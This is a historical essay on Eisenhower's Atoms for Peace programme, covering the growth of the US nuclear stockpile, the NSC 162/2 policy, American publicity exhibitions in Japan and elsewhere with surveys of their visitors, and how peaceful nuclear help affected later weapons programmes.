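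The arsenal's total explosive power rose first, from 339 megatons in 1954 to more than 17,000 in 1957, as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile. From 1958 to 1960 the number of weapons rose from 7,345 to 18,638, while total explosive power rose by only 18 per cent, so most of the new weapons must have been fairly small. Many of these were for battlefields, air defence and ships, not for destroying cities. Total explosive power fell by almost half in 1961, but the number of weapons kept rising until 1967, when it peaked at 31,255, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

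The declassified table also lists the weapons that the United States built and retired each year. From 1954 to 1960 the country built 21,837 and retired 4,368. In 1959 and 1960 it built more than 7,000 a year, or about 19 a day. Each year's total equals the previous total plus the weapons built minus those retired, so the series is at least internally consistent.

### The New Look

Eisenhower approved the policy behind this growth, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953, thirty-nine days before he spoke at the United Nations. In this review of basic security policy, the National Security Council (1953) wanted to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. It was worried about money because the government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in the 1953 fiscal year and expected another of $3.8 billion, and tax cuts worth $5 billion a year were due in January.

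Nuclear weapons offered a way to spend less. The Council judged that NATO, the Western military alliance, had too few troops to stop a full Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe. Matching the Soviet armies would have meant paying, feeding and equipping many more soldiers every year. The Council chose instead to deter an attack with the threat of "massive retaliatory damage", and to do so "at the lowest feasible cost". It expected allies to supply most of the ground troops for local wars. The policy became known as the New Look.

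The Council saw that its plan would weaken once both sides had plenty of bombs, because an American threat to start a general war over a small attack would lose much of its force. Smaller battlefield nuclear weapons looked like one way around the problem, and the surge in small warheads at the end of the decade fits that reasoning.

In the best-known sentence of NSC 162/2, in paragraph 39b, the Council wrote that if fighting broke out, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". It added that officials should not make this policy public without consulting the Council again. Cutler had briefed members on the paper the day before Eisenhower approved it. According to the State Department's published record, he listed "normalization of atomic weapons" among its main points.

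Officials soon disagreed about what the sentence meant. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, Walter Bedell Smith (1953) told Eisenhower that the State Department read paragraph 39b mainly as permission for the military to plan on having the weapons, not as a decision already made to use them in every war. State wanted the president to decide case by case, because using them in a limited war might widen the fighting or lose the support of allies. The Defense Department disagreed. By 1956 the Council had settled on wording that left the decision with the president but kept the main idea. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes the policy, which was to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons" for use in general war and in smaller operations that the president authorised.

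NSC 162/2 also limited how much diplomacy could affect the buildup. The Council wanted to keep settlements with Moscow possible and wanted allies to believe that Washington desired them, but "we must not allow the possibility of such settlements to delay or reduce" the effort to build up strength. Besides distrusting Moscow, the Council thought Soviet leaders might become more willing to negotiate as the West grew stronger, so a member could sincerely support both the buildup and the talks. But Eisenhower had approved this rule before he made his offer at the United Nations, and under it the offer could not slow the buildup, however sincerely he meant it.

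### Uranium for peace and uranium for the military

Eisenhower said in his speech that he wanted to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles. We can see how far his later offers could have done this by comparing the uranium he promised for peaceful use with the uranium the United States was making.

After an early promise of 200 kilograms, Eisenhower set aside 40,000 kilograms of U-235 in February 1956, half for users in the United States and half for other countries. Scientific American's *U.S. Forbids Uranium Sales to Soviet Union* (1956) reported the amount as 88,000 pounds and noted that the Soviet Union and its satellites could have none of it. In October 1956 he offered the future IAEA 5,000 kilograms, taken from the 20,000 he had already promised to foreign countries.

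In July 1957 Eisenhower added 59,800 kilograms of uranium-235, bringing the total to 100,000, again split equally between home and abroad. In the White House's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available* (1957), he valued the whole amount at about $1.7 billion, or $17 a gram. Customers would buy or lease it over a number of years, so the 100,000 kilograms was a ceiling on future supplies. Officials also made supplies to foreign countries subject to military needs and limited nearly all of the uranium to 20 per cent U-235, well below bomb grade.

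The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists the enrichment plants' yearly output. The highly enriched uranium they produced in 1953 contained 6,766 kilograms of U-235, and what they produced in 1960 contained 76,557. The total for 1954 through 1960 was about 340,000 kilograms. The department later calculated how much highly enriched uranium the country had exported for peaceful use, which can be compared with the promises.

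| Uranium | U-235 (kilograms) | Share of 1954–60 production |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium produced, 1954–60 | 340,000 | 100% |
| Promised for peaceful use at home and abroad by July 1957 | 100,000 | 29% |
| Promised to foreign countries, included above | 50,000 | 15% |
| Promised to the IAEA, included above | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| Highly enriched uranium exported for peaceful use, 1957–96 | 18,600 | 5% |

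In *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*, Frank von Hippel (2011) independently checked the department's production figures. He compared its declared enriched uranium production with older government data on how much enrichment work the plants had done, and the two matched reasonably well up to about 1964. Declared plutonium production was also reasonably consistent with the heat the reactors had given off.

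The shares in the table are only rough. Some of the 340,000 kilograms fuelled submarines, research reactors and the reactors that made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. The plants also fed about 2 per cent of it back in as raw material, so the total counts a little uranium twice. The total leaves out plutonium, which all came from military reactors. The export figure covers almost forty years but leaves out the weaker uranium that the United States sold as fuel for power stations. Even if the foreign half of the promised uranium had all been taken from military production in those seven years, the plants would still have added about 290,000 kilograms.

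The peaceful offers of uranium were large by the standards of 1953. All the highly enriched uranium the country had made by the end of that year contained about 19,900 kilograms of U-235, almost exactly the amount Eisenhower promised to foreign countries in February 1956. By 1957 the plants were making more than twice that amount in a year, and could produce the 5,000 kilograms offered to the IAEA in little more than five weeks. Whether or not the peace campaign helped the arsenal grow, the buildup helped the campaign, because the plants that supplied the arsenal also made enough uranium for the peaceful offers to be practical.

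### Who ordered the factories?

The speech can't have started the buildup, because Truman's government had already started most of the factories. The Atomic Energy Commission approved one addition to the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee in March 1949, before the first Soviet test, and two more after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. It began building a second plant at Paducah, Kentucky, in 1951 and a third at Portsmouth, Ohio, in 1952. The Portsmouth plant, which opened in stages between 1954 and 1956, made about half of the highly enriched uranium produced in 1960. The timing was similar for plutonium. Thirteen of the fourteen reactors that made it for weapons were running by the end of 1955, and reactors of that size take years to build.

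Truman had also decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which accounts for most of the later rise in explosive power. The number of warheads was already growing quickly before Eisenhower's speech, by about 62 per cent a year from 1949 to 1953, compared with 49 per cent a year afterwards. The fall in the growth rate is evidence against the idea that the peace campaign set off the growth, but it is weak evidence, because a small stockpile can easily grow by a large percentage, and the yearly additions were much bigger later on.

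Truman's government built the capacity, but Eisenhower's decided how hard to use it. Operators at Savannah River in South Carolina raised the reactors' power from an initial rating of 378 megawatts to an average of more than 2,000 by 1964. Annual production rose from 2,619 weapons in 1958 to 7,088 in 1959, three years after the last enrichment plant was fully open. Eisenhower could have stopped well short of that. He had told the United Nations that having more weapons could not protect anyone from a surprise attack, but he still approved the policy that produced them.

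So the campaign might have mattered in the later years, by making it easier for Eisenhower to use the capacity he had inherited. The jump in 1959 is not good evidence of this, because it came more than five years after the speech, and the growing supply of uranium and the military's interest in smaller weapons explain it well enough.

### Did the campaign win consent?

The best evidence that the campaign could have helped is in NSC 162/2 itself, where the Council described several problems of consent:

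- American bombers would need foreign bases for years to come, and the countries that hosted them would take the risk only if they thought it made them safer.
- Many Europeans feared that American policy would drag them into a general war, and they were pressing for new talks with Moscow.
- Many countries outside both blocs distrusted the West and would need American policies that were "not related solely to anti-communism".
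- Americans had to support the cost, which was the problem behind Operation Candor.

The speech suited all four. Eisenhower offered talks, promised electricity to poorer countries and told Americans how strong the Soviet Union was becoming. Some officials in 1953 also hoped that peaceful uses would make people less afraid of atomic weapons. This hope is good evidence of a motive but much weaker evidence that the campaign worked, because officials who try to win consent often fail, or find that they would have had it anyway.

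If the campaign eased the buildup anywhere, it was probably in placing weapons abroad, where the United States needed other governments' consent. It could build warheads in Tennessee, Ohio and Texas without asking any foreign government, but to keep them in West Germany or Italy, it needed the government there to agree. The Council also told officials to get allies' advance consent to the use of nuclear weapons from bases on their soil. A newspaper headline reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015) gives some idea of the scale that followed. According to the headline, NATO's forces had about 7,000 warheads, and Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, said the number had doubled in five years. That would mean they had about 3,500 by the early 1960s at the latest.

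But allied governments had strong reasons of their own to accept these weapons. The Council noted that they had no comparable atomic force and depended on the American one. Many of them doubted that they could pay for large armies without "intolerable political and economic strains". American warheads let them spend less on soldiers, just as the New Look let Washington spend less. Governments that wanted inexpensive protection did not need a research reactor as a reason to accept the warheads, although the reactor may have helped them win over voters.

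Eisenhower mentioned the growing stockpile in his speech, which makes it hard to argue that the campaign was meant to hide the buildup. But he may have wanted people to get used to the buildup, and mentioning it alongside a generous offer would have been a good way to do that. He also did not tell his listeners how many warheads the stockpile held, or that five weeks earlier he had approved the secret instruction to treat them like other munitions.

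To show that the campaign made the buildup easier, a historian would need to find someone who could have held it back but changed their mind partly because of the peaceful programme. This could be a European cabinet that hesitated over American warheads, then cited the reactors and isotopes when it agreed to take them. It could also be a congressional committee that had doubts about the cost, then approved the spending for the same reason. The papers of 1953 show that American officials worried about such resistance before the campaign began, but not that the campaign overcame it.

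The stockpile figures can't show whether the campaign helped the arsenal grow, because they would look much the same whether it had removed a real obstacle or there had never been one. There is also no similar country that built such an arsenal without a peace campaign to serve as a comparison. The dates rule out the campaign as the cause of the buildup, but it may still have made foreign governments and their voters more willing to accept American weapons. That depends on whether the campaign changed what people abroad thought, which American officials tried to measure with opinion surveys.

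## How was the peaceful atom promoted abroad, and did it persuade?

In the 1950s, hundreds of thousands of people queued to see American exhibitions about the peaceful atom. When American officials surveyed visitors in Japan, more visitors thought well of the United States after the exhibition than before it. But the survey covered only people who chose to come, and half of them said, both before and after, that they worried about military uses of atomic energy.

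### Who ran the campaign

Several agencies promoted the peaceful atom abroad, and the Operations Coordinating Board tried to coordinate them. Eisenhower had created the board in September 1953 to see that departments carried out national security policy together. Its working group on nuclear energy included the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), USIA and the CIA. According to the board's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1956), the group had met thirty-nine times by May 1956, and part of its job was to get the greatest "psychological advantage" from peaceful projects. The group also advised on how and when to announce bomb tests in the Pacific, and on how to reveal that an army howitzer could fire atomic shells.

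The group saw the two jobs as connected. In the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954), the group wrote that the Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, had given the peaceful atom more consistent attention than any other subject. The group valued it as a cheerful theme and as a "counterbalance to negative reactions abroad", such as protests against American tests. This is better evidence of the campaign's purpose than the hopes of 1953, because it describes what broadcasters were already doing.

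USIA handled most of the publicity. By late 1954 it had exhibitions open in São Paulo and Berlin and another touring eighteen Italian cities, and it was preparing more for Belgium, India, Pakistan and the Middle East. It was also making three short films and arranging fifteen foreign-language editions of a book on the atom by Gordon Dean, a former AEC chairman. Audiences in 34 countries watched newsreel footage supplied by the agency without learning its source. The agency also cultivated professional groups, and three international meetings, including a congress of women doctors in Italy, passed resolutions supporting Eisenhower's proposal. A newspaper reader would probably have taken these for independent endorsements.

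In June 1955 the agency called Hans Tuch back from Berlin to lead a task force of four. He had been running an exhibition there built around a huge replica of a reactor. Tuch (2018) recalled in *USIA Promoting Peaceful Nuclear Energy* that he toured three American atomic laboratories to learn the subject and then helped set up the shows in Tokyo and New Delhi. Abbott Washburn, the agency's deputy director, came by almost daily to offer money and staff. Washburn had worked on Eisenhower's 1952 campaign. In a recollection published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he said the president trusted this kind of work because he believed it had shortened the Second World War.

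Private firms also promoted the peaceful atom, for their own reasons. General Dynamics, which built submarines and wanted to sell reactors, commissioned a series of Atoms for Peace posters from its art director, Erik Nitsche. The Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations* reproduces some of them. Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge* mentioned without comment that Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator for the new international agency, was also president of the American Machine & Foundry Company. By 1957, about a dozen American companies offered research reactors for export.

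USIA had more trouble finding a sponsor for an award for peaceful work on atomic energy. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, was willing but had no money, and several foundations had not agreed to help by the end of 1954. The next year the Ford Motor Company Fund gave $1 million for an Atoms for Peace Award, and the physicist Niels Bohr received the first one in 1957.

The total cost of the campaign is hard to establish because several agencies and many local sponsors paid for it. In May 1956 the working group was still arranging for a summary of what its own members had committed. For the Tokyo exhibition, the sponsoring newspaper, the *Yomiuri*, put the cost of building and shipping just the American-made displays at more than 100 million yen, or about $280,000 at the official rate. Adult tickets cost 50 yen, so even if every visitor had paid full price, sales would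 have brought in only about 18 million yen.

### A working reactor in Geneva

The campaign's best exhibit was a real reactor, which American engineers built at Oak Ridge and flew to Geneva for the United Nations conference of 8 to 20 August 1955. Its core sat at the bottom of a deep tank, a design called a "swimming-pool" reactor, and visitors could look down through the water at its blue glow. The Swiss government bought it afterwards.

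Scientists at the Geneva conference exchanged work that their governments had until recently kept secret, and the proceedings filled seventeen volumes. In a review of the programme, the State Department and AEC (1957) called the conference the programme's greatest concrete accomplishment so far. The United States had proposed the conference, so they were judging their own government's idea. But the Soviet Union, which had not joined Eisenhower's fuel bank, did take part, and the United Nations held a second conference in 1958.

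The conference also taught delegates how difficult nuclear power was. The State Department and the AEC thought it had helped other countries understand the costs and long timetables. So the campaign's most impressive event probably made experts more cautious about the cheap electricity that publicity had led many people to expect.

### Japan after the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, about 150 kilometres away, and contaminated all 23 crew members. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Anxious people sent water samples to universities for testing, and makers of Geiger counters could not keep up with demand. A petition against nuclear weapons had collected more than 30 million signatures by August 1955, when its supporters met in Hiroshima.

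American officials reacted within weeks. The historian Bruno's *L'exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l'énergie atomique (1955-1957)* cites a paper of 22 April 1954 in which the Operations Coordinating Board listed ways to offset unfavourable Japanese attitudes to the hydrogen bomb. One proposal was to find out whether the Japanese would welcome a large joint exhibition on peaceful uses. The board intended the exhibition to be permanent, but it toured eleven places between November 1955 and August 1957.

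The Americans had a keen partner in Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the *Yomiuri* newspaper. He won a seat in parliament in 1955 on a platform of peaceful nuclear energy and then, as the Hiroshima Peace Media Center records, became the first chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. His paper began advertising the Tokyo show six months before it opened. Other newspapers sponsored the exhibition elsewhere, including the *Asahi* in Kyoto and Osaka. Sponsorship by trusted papers gave the exhibition credibility and made hostile coverage less likely. Even so, the *Asahi* did not report on its rival's show in Tokyo.

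Visitors to Tokyo's Hibiya Park saw a full-size model of an American research reactor and could try "magic hands", remote-controlled claws for handling radioactive material. The complete guided tour took at least an hour and a half. U.S. Information Agency (1955) staff in Tokyo estimated that about 350,000 people came in six weeks, and the *Yomiuri* counted 367,669. Nearly half were students and a third were office workers. Visitors bought some 200,000 brochures, and the money helped reduce the newspaper's losses. This is evidence against the claim in the memoirs of Hidetoshi Shibata, one of Shoriki's executives, that the Americans had paid for everything.

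More than two million people in Japan, about one in forty-five, visited one of the shows. The German exhibitions had drawn roughly a million people and the one in New Delhi about two million. These totals may not reflect interest in atomic energy. Okayama, a city of 256,000, reported 800,000 visitors, but they were attending an industrial fair where atomic energy was only one of three themes.

The exhibition's most delicate stop was Hiroshima, where it opened on 27 May 1956 in the Peace Memorial Museum, which normally displayed objects damaged by the atomic bomb. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2*, these objects were moved to a community centre during the exhibition because the American side had asked for them to be removed. About 110,000 people came. Some citizens strongly supported nuclear energy because they wanted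 to find meaning in the deaths of people they had loved, so it would be wrong to treat them as simply fooled by American publicity.

### What the surveys found

The Tokyo staff questioned visitors before and after the tour and cabled the results to Washington on 16 December 1955.

| Visitors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expected to benefit personally from atomic energy | about 76% | 87% |
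| wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% |
| thought the United States had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% |
| thought the Soviet Union had | 19% | 9% |
| thought the United States sincerely wanted to share its knowledge | 41% | 53% |

The staff called the show an outstanding success, and every figure moved in the direction they wanted. The largest gains were in America's reputation, one of their two main objectives. But after the full tour, 47 per cent of visitors were still not convinced that the United States sincerely wanted to share what it knew.

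The surveys have serious weaknesses. The staff did not say in the cable how many people they had asked. They questioned visitors on the spot, when the tour was fresh and visitors may have been answering politely, so the results can't show whether the change lasted. The visitors were also more favourable than most people to begin with. Three quarters of them already wanted large-scale atomic research, whereas only 51 per cent of people in a *Yomiuri* poll that summer expressed interest in peaceful nuclear energy. The questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

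Bruno reports combined results from six of the exhibitions, where visitors were surveyed before and after their visit. The share who expected to benefit personally rose from 74 to 85 per cent, while the share who worried that atomic energy might serve military purposes stayed at 50 per cent. He points out that the displays did not deal with weapons, which may explain why that worry did not change. This is probably the most useful figure in the surveys for judging whether the campaign made American weapons more acceptable, because visitors could come to like the peaceful atom without becoming less afraid of the bomb.

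The exhibitions could not have changed national opinion much through their visitors alone. About one Japanese person in forty-five attended, so even if the 12-point rise in belief in American sincerity occurred at every stop and never faded, it would have changed the minds of roughly a quarter of one per cent of the population. Any larger effect would have had to come through newspapers and radio. Japan Press Weekly, which the Japanese Communist Party publishes, cites a USIA figure of 18,000 hours of atomic programmes supplied to Japanese stations in the year to September 1955. That is about 49 hours a day, so it must be a total across many stations, but it still suggests a great deal of broadcasting.

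The exhibition never visited Shikoku, one of Japan's four main islands. Pollsters could have better tested its effect by asking the same questions of random samples there and on an island it did visit, before and after the tour. Bruno cites no such survey.

In November 1955, with the show still open, CIA officers in Tokyo nevertheless reported "an initial success" against Communist propaganda on atomic energy (CIA 1955). The CIA also received a report, which it marked as unevaluated, that the Socialist leader Inejiro Asanuma had left the October preview enthusiastic and had reversed his position on pooling atomic materials. The informant was the wife of a lawyer closely connected with the show.

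A more basic reason to doubt the claims of a turnabout is that Parliament had voted its first money for a reactor in March 1954, twenty months before the Tokyo exhibition opened. Takekawa (2023) finds in *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* that the *Asahi*, the *Mainichi* and the *Yomiuri* all supported peaceful nuclear power from the 1940s, while distinguishing it from weapons. If he is right, the campaign encouraged a view that Japanese editors already held.

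Even then, the exhibitions may have helped to prevent the Lucky Dragon incident from turning people against reactors as well as bombs. There is a hint of this in the *Yomiuri* itself, where a columnist complained on 24 November 1955 that the press had almost ignored radioactive rain in Niigata, which would have been front-page news a year before. He feared that enthusiasm for peaceful uses was making people forget the danger of weapons. The column is good evidence that attention had shifted, though it can't show how much the exhibition contributed.

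Evidence from other countries is thinner. In 1957 the State Department and the AEC relied on a trade magazine's poll in which 75 per cent of respondents named the United States as the leader in peaceful atomic energy. The poll covered only 102 people in eleven countries, and many of them were industrialists or atomic specialists. The two agencies also said that the campaign had made the American position on nuclear testing more acceptable across the non-Communist world, but conceded that its achievement "cannot be measured". They may have been right, though this was the opinion of officials whose own programme was under review.

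### Promises of electricity

The campaign was strongest where it offered something people badly wanted, which in poorer countries was electric power. But electric power was also what the Americans had least of to deliver. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders have since suggested he was thinking of fusion, but few listeners would have distinguished it from fission.

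Officials were privately much less confident. In December 1954 the Operations Coordinating Board's working group warned that the world expected more of nuclear power than the technology and the costs justified. Opinion leaders in poorer countries tended to see the American programme as a cure for basic economic problems, and were more interested in acquiring complete power stations than in training people to run them. Industrial countries were waiting to see whether they would get actual machines.

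The group proposed two responses. USIA should explain the technical difficulties, so that nobody could accuse the United States of "deliberately withholding a boon to mankind", and policy makers should consider foreign interest when deciding how fast to develop power reactors. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report of the OCB on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1954), a draft from a month earlier, had already included both points. The final version added a blunter warning that Washington had to balance its publicity against its ability "to make good on its propaganda promises".

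By 1957 the United States had not kept its promises. It had signed power-reactor agreements with eight countries, but it had budgeted no grants for foreign power stations, and no country had asked the government's Export-Import Bank for a loan to build one. The AEC was supporting four small plants of a size suitable for export, and expected American builders to finish them between 1959 and 1962. Poor countries would therefore wait at least six years after Eisenhower's 1953 speech to see even a prototype.

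The State Department and the AEC changed what they offered poorer countries, concentrating on basic science, training, and radioisotopes for medicine and farming, all of which they could actually supply. They thought that most officials had been alert to "the danger of over-selling", and that the promise was as great as in 1954 but the obstacles were easier to see. Foreign audiences had noticed the obstacles too. In February 1957 the Operations Coordinating Board found that people overseas still accepted American leadership but had become more sceptical of public statements and wanted to see specific projects.

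### The Soviet offers

Competition with Moscow made it harder for Washington to lower expectations. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid in June 1954, more than three years before the United States had one of commercial scale. In January 1955 it offered nuclear help to China and several eastern European allies. Soviet propagandists also accused the Americans, with some justification, of weakening Eisenhower's original proposal.

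The effect on American promises was clearest in late 1954, when the government set aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material for the future international agency. The Operations Coordinating Board noted that publicists were using the gift to refute the Soviet charge. In March 1955 Eisenhower approved an urgent study of a nuclear-powered merchant ship that could travel the world to "dramatize" the American programme, and in October 1956 he ordered work to go ahead as fast as possible on the ship, which would carry cargo and about a hundred passengers. Private shipping companies had no pressing need for one, so a large part of the case for building it was its value as a display.

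The Soviet offers were modest. In 1957 the State Department and the AEC judged that they posed no significant challenge. Outside the Communist countries, the agencies found, Moscow had mostly offered isotopes and training, except in Yugoslavia and Egypt. They saw Soviet agreements with individual countries as imitations of American ones. American officials seem to have been responding less to what Moscow had given than to what it might offer next, and to the embarrassment of appearing second. Critics already claimed that the United States was behind because Britain and the Soviet Union planned more nuclear generating capacity. The two agencies replied that this comparison ignored differences in fuel supplies and the "dual purpose" of many British and Soviet reactors, which made plutonium as well as power.

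Governments that wanted nuclear help could use the rivalry to bargain. The exhibitions had drawn their largest crowds in India, but the State Department and the AEC found its government reluctant to depend on the United States and determined to avoid safeguards. In 1960, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* passed on reports that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit with "no strings attached", which in practice meant no safeguards. The United States therefore risked losing influence in India if it insisted on inspections that Moscow did not require.

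## How did peaceful help bring some countries closer to a bomb?

The dispute over inspections in India mattered because a reactor that nobody inspects can supply a weapons programme. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, which critics often list with India, also received American nuclear help, but nobody has shown that an American reactor made bomb material for any of them. They got training, research and a respectable reason to work on nuclear energy, and it is hard to say how much time these saved them.

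### What a weapons programme could gain

A government that wants a bomb needs a design, nuclear material and people who can work with it. The material is usually the hardest to get. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in Asterisk that plants that make highly enriched uranium and plutonium need special scrutiny because these materials are the limiting factor.

The United States could share know-how more easily than anything else. Within a year of Eisenhower's speech, it had declassified hundreds of studies and reports, according to Peter Lavoy, a former Pentagon official, in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. Governments presented more than a thousand papers at the 1955 Geneva conference, according to the IAEA, and the American exhibit drew 36,200 people in two weeks. According to *Geneva Conference*, a record of the organisers' reports,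 foreign visitors were very interested in the fuel elements, which the AEC had kept secret until then. A fuel element is a rod or plate of uranium sealed in metal, and making one that neither leaks nor warps is one of the harder parts of building a reactor. Publishing this knowledge spared other countries some trial and error. It also helped countries that had signed no agreement, and inspectors could not check how those countries used it.

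American laboratories taught foreign scientists to run reactors, handle radioactive fuel with remote tools and measure neutrons. A plutonium plant needs chemists and engineers with the same skills, though none of this is bomb design. *Distillations* quotes Homi Sethna, who later chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, calling the first cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built". He was speaking of the whole programme, including power stations, so his remark is weaker evidence about the bomb.

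The small reactors that the United States gave away made plutonium slowly. As a rule of thumb, a 5-megawatt reactor fueled with natural uranium would have to run constantly for more than three years to make enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb. Most of the American reactors used enriched uranium and made much less plutonium.

The enriched fuel was a more direct risk. Chemists can turn fresh fuel that is about 90 per cent U-235 into bomb material in weeks by removing the other metals. IAEA inspectors treat 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The core of a 5-megawatt reactor holds only a few kilograms, so a government would have to seize several cores' worth at once. Iraq planned something like this in 1990 with French and Soviet fuel from its research reactors, but the Gulf War stopped the work.

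Heavy water let a country skip enrichment. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons so that they split U-235 efficiently. Ordinary water slows them but also absorbs so many that natural uranium cannot keep a chain reaction going in it. Heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom carries an extra neutron, absorbs very few. With enough of it, a country can run a reactor on natural uranium, and such a reactor also makes plenty of plutonium. Few countries produced heavy water in the 1950s, because extracting it takes a large plant and a lot of power.

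A country with used fuel still had to separate the plutonium from it. The American export policy of March 1955 "ordinarily" required countries to send the fuel to the United States for this step, which was a sensible step to control. But the chemistry had now been published, and a country that bought its reactor elsewhere and fuelled it with its own uranium did not have to send the used fuel to the United States.

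Peaceful help also gave governments political cover to buy equipment and train staff in the open, and leave the decision about weapons until later. Lavoy notes that cheap Western help allowed supporters of nuclear energy to convince national leaders that reactors, enrichment and plutonium separation were within reach. Some of those leaders may not have wanted a bomb at the time, but if they or their successors changed their minds, they already had laboratories and staff to convert to weapons work.

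### The most expensive part

An AEC analyst made a rough estimate of what the main pieces would cost. In October 1955 Harold Knapp showed a State Department official the first draft of a paper on the controls needed for American fuel sent abroad. The official's notes survive as the State Department's *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). Knapp thought the main threat would come from power reactors and plutonium separation, rather than from the material that the United States gave away. He estimated that any reasonably industrial country could build:

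- a plant to separate about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for about half a million dollars, using the open literature;
- a natural-uranium reactor to make 20 to 25 kilograms a year for 10 to 15 million dollars.

He named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina among the many countries where the threat of a weapons capability was "not remote".

On these figures, the reactor made up at least 95 per cent of the cost of producing enough plutonium for about three bombs a year. Knapp's price for the separation plant looks very low for a building that has to handle intensely radioactive fuel. But even if the true price was ten times higher, the reactor would still make up two thirds of the cost or more.

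Help with a large natural-uranium reactor probably saved a weapons programme the most money, and most likely the most time, because such reactors take years to build. Help with separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel would come next, because the plutonium can't be used in a bomb until then. Training would have saved the most time in a country with few nuclear scientists, and less in one like India, which already had good physicists.

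The United States rarely gave away the technology most useful for making a bomb. It usually gave a small reactor with enriched fuel, and any account of American responsibility has to consider that the large natural-uranium reactors in the cases below came from Canada and France. The main exception was American heavy water, which made a large natural-uranium reactor possible.

### Molotov's paper of 27 April 1954

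The Soviet government had raised the problem a year and a half before Knapp. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a draft from 1956, places the warning in a paper that Molotov handed to Dulles in Geneva on 27 April 1954, though writers often retell it as something he told Dulles in conversation. The paper was supposed to answer an American outline of the proposed agency, but the Soviets mostly ignored the outline and repeated their demand for a ban on using atomic weapons.

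They argued that Eisenhower's small contributions would not reduce the material going into weapons. They added that reactors generating electricity on an industrial scale also produce weapon material, so spreading peaceful uses would increase the world's supply of fissionable material, with nothing to limit it.

Dulles replied to Molotov informally on 1 May, and a formal reply followed on 9 July. The Americans said their proposal had never been meant to control weapons. They argued that people could devise ways to stop governments diverting material from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. They also thought that countries with this knowledge were obliged to share it, and they were ready to go ahead without the Soviet Union. In 1954, however, no international system of safeguards against diversion was working.

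Relations were poor that summer. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) identifies an article of 29 May as the first public Soviet rejection of the pool. According to Papers Past's *Report On Talks With Soviet*, Dulles told reporters in August that the latest Soviet note was 99 per cent negative. But Moscow kept returning to the question of diversion. In November the Americans suggested a joint study by experts. The Soviet government agreed but complained that it had to raise the matter for the third time.

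Experts from both sides and other countries met briefly in Geneva in 1955. The National Security Archive's *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* lists some of the ideas raised there. Countries would disclose everything they did under an agreement, and inspectors would check stores, reactors and chemical plants. Someone suggested mixing a strongly radioactive tracer into the material, such as cobalt-60 into plutonium, to make it easier to track. Another suggestion was to limit most power reactors to fuel enriched to 5 per cent. A State Department official who described the meeting to Dulles that October still believed that inspectors could control power reactors "in the right circumstances". He also thought that Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

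The Soviet warning was technically right, but Moscow did not act as though the danger worried it much. It offered nuclear help to China and several eastern European allies only nine months after Molotov delivered the paper. Soviet engineers also knew from their own work that one reactor could both generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons. Some years later, TIME's *Russian Surprise* described a Soviet power reactor that produced 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, and the head of the Soviet delegation practically admitted that it was mainly for making weapons plutonium.

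Molotov's warning was also about power stations, but India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that generated no electricity. Smaller reactors brought about the danger he described sooner than a reader of his paper might have expected.

### What American officials knew

American officials already knew of the connection Molotov pointed out between the peaceful and military atom. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had written in 1946 that the two were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". According to a State Department record, Robert Bowie, the department's head of policy planning, saw in late December 1953 that a pool would bring the same kinds of danger as any other control scheme. He thought a small pool would be less worrying than a large one.

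The doubts continued once the programme was under way. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, recommended dropping plans for nuclear power plants abroad for the time being because of the trouble they would cause for security. He may have been thinking of secrets reaching Moscow as much as of new countries building bombs. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, told Gerard Smith, a State Department adviser on atomic energy, that without effective international controls even India, once it was making plutonium, "would go into the weapons business".

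Officials went ahead anyway partly because they feared that Moscow would win over poorer countries by helping them first. Many also believed they had a duty to put such an important discovery to wide use, and Lavoy thinks they were too confident that they could control what other governments did.

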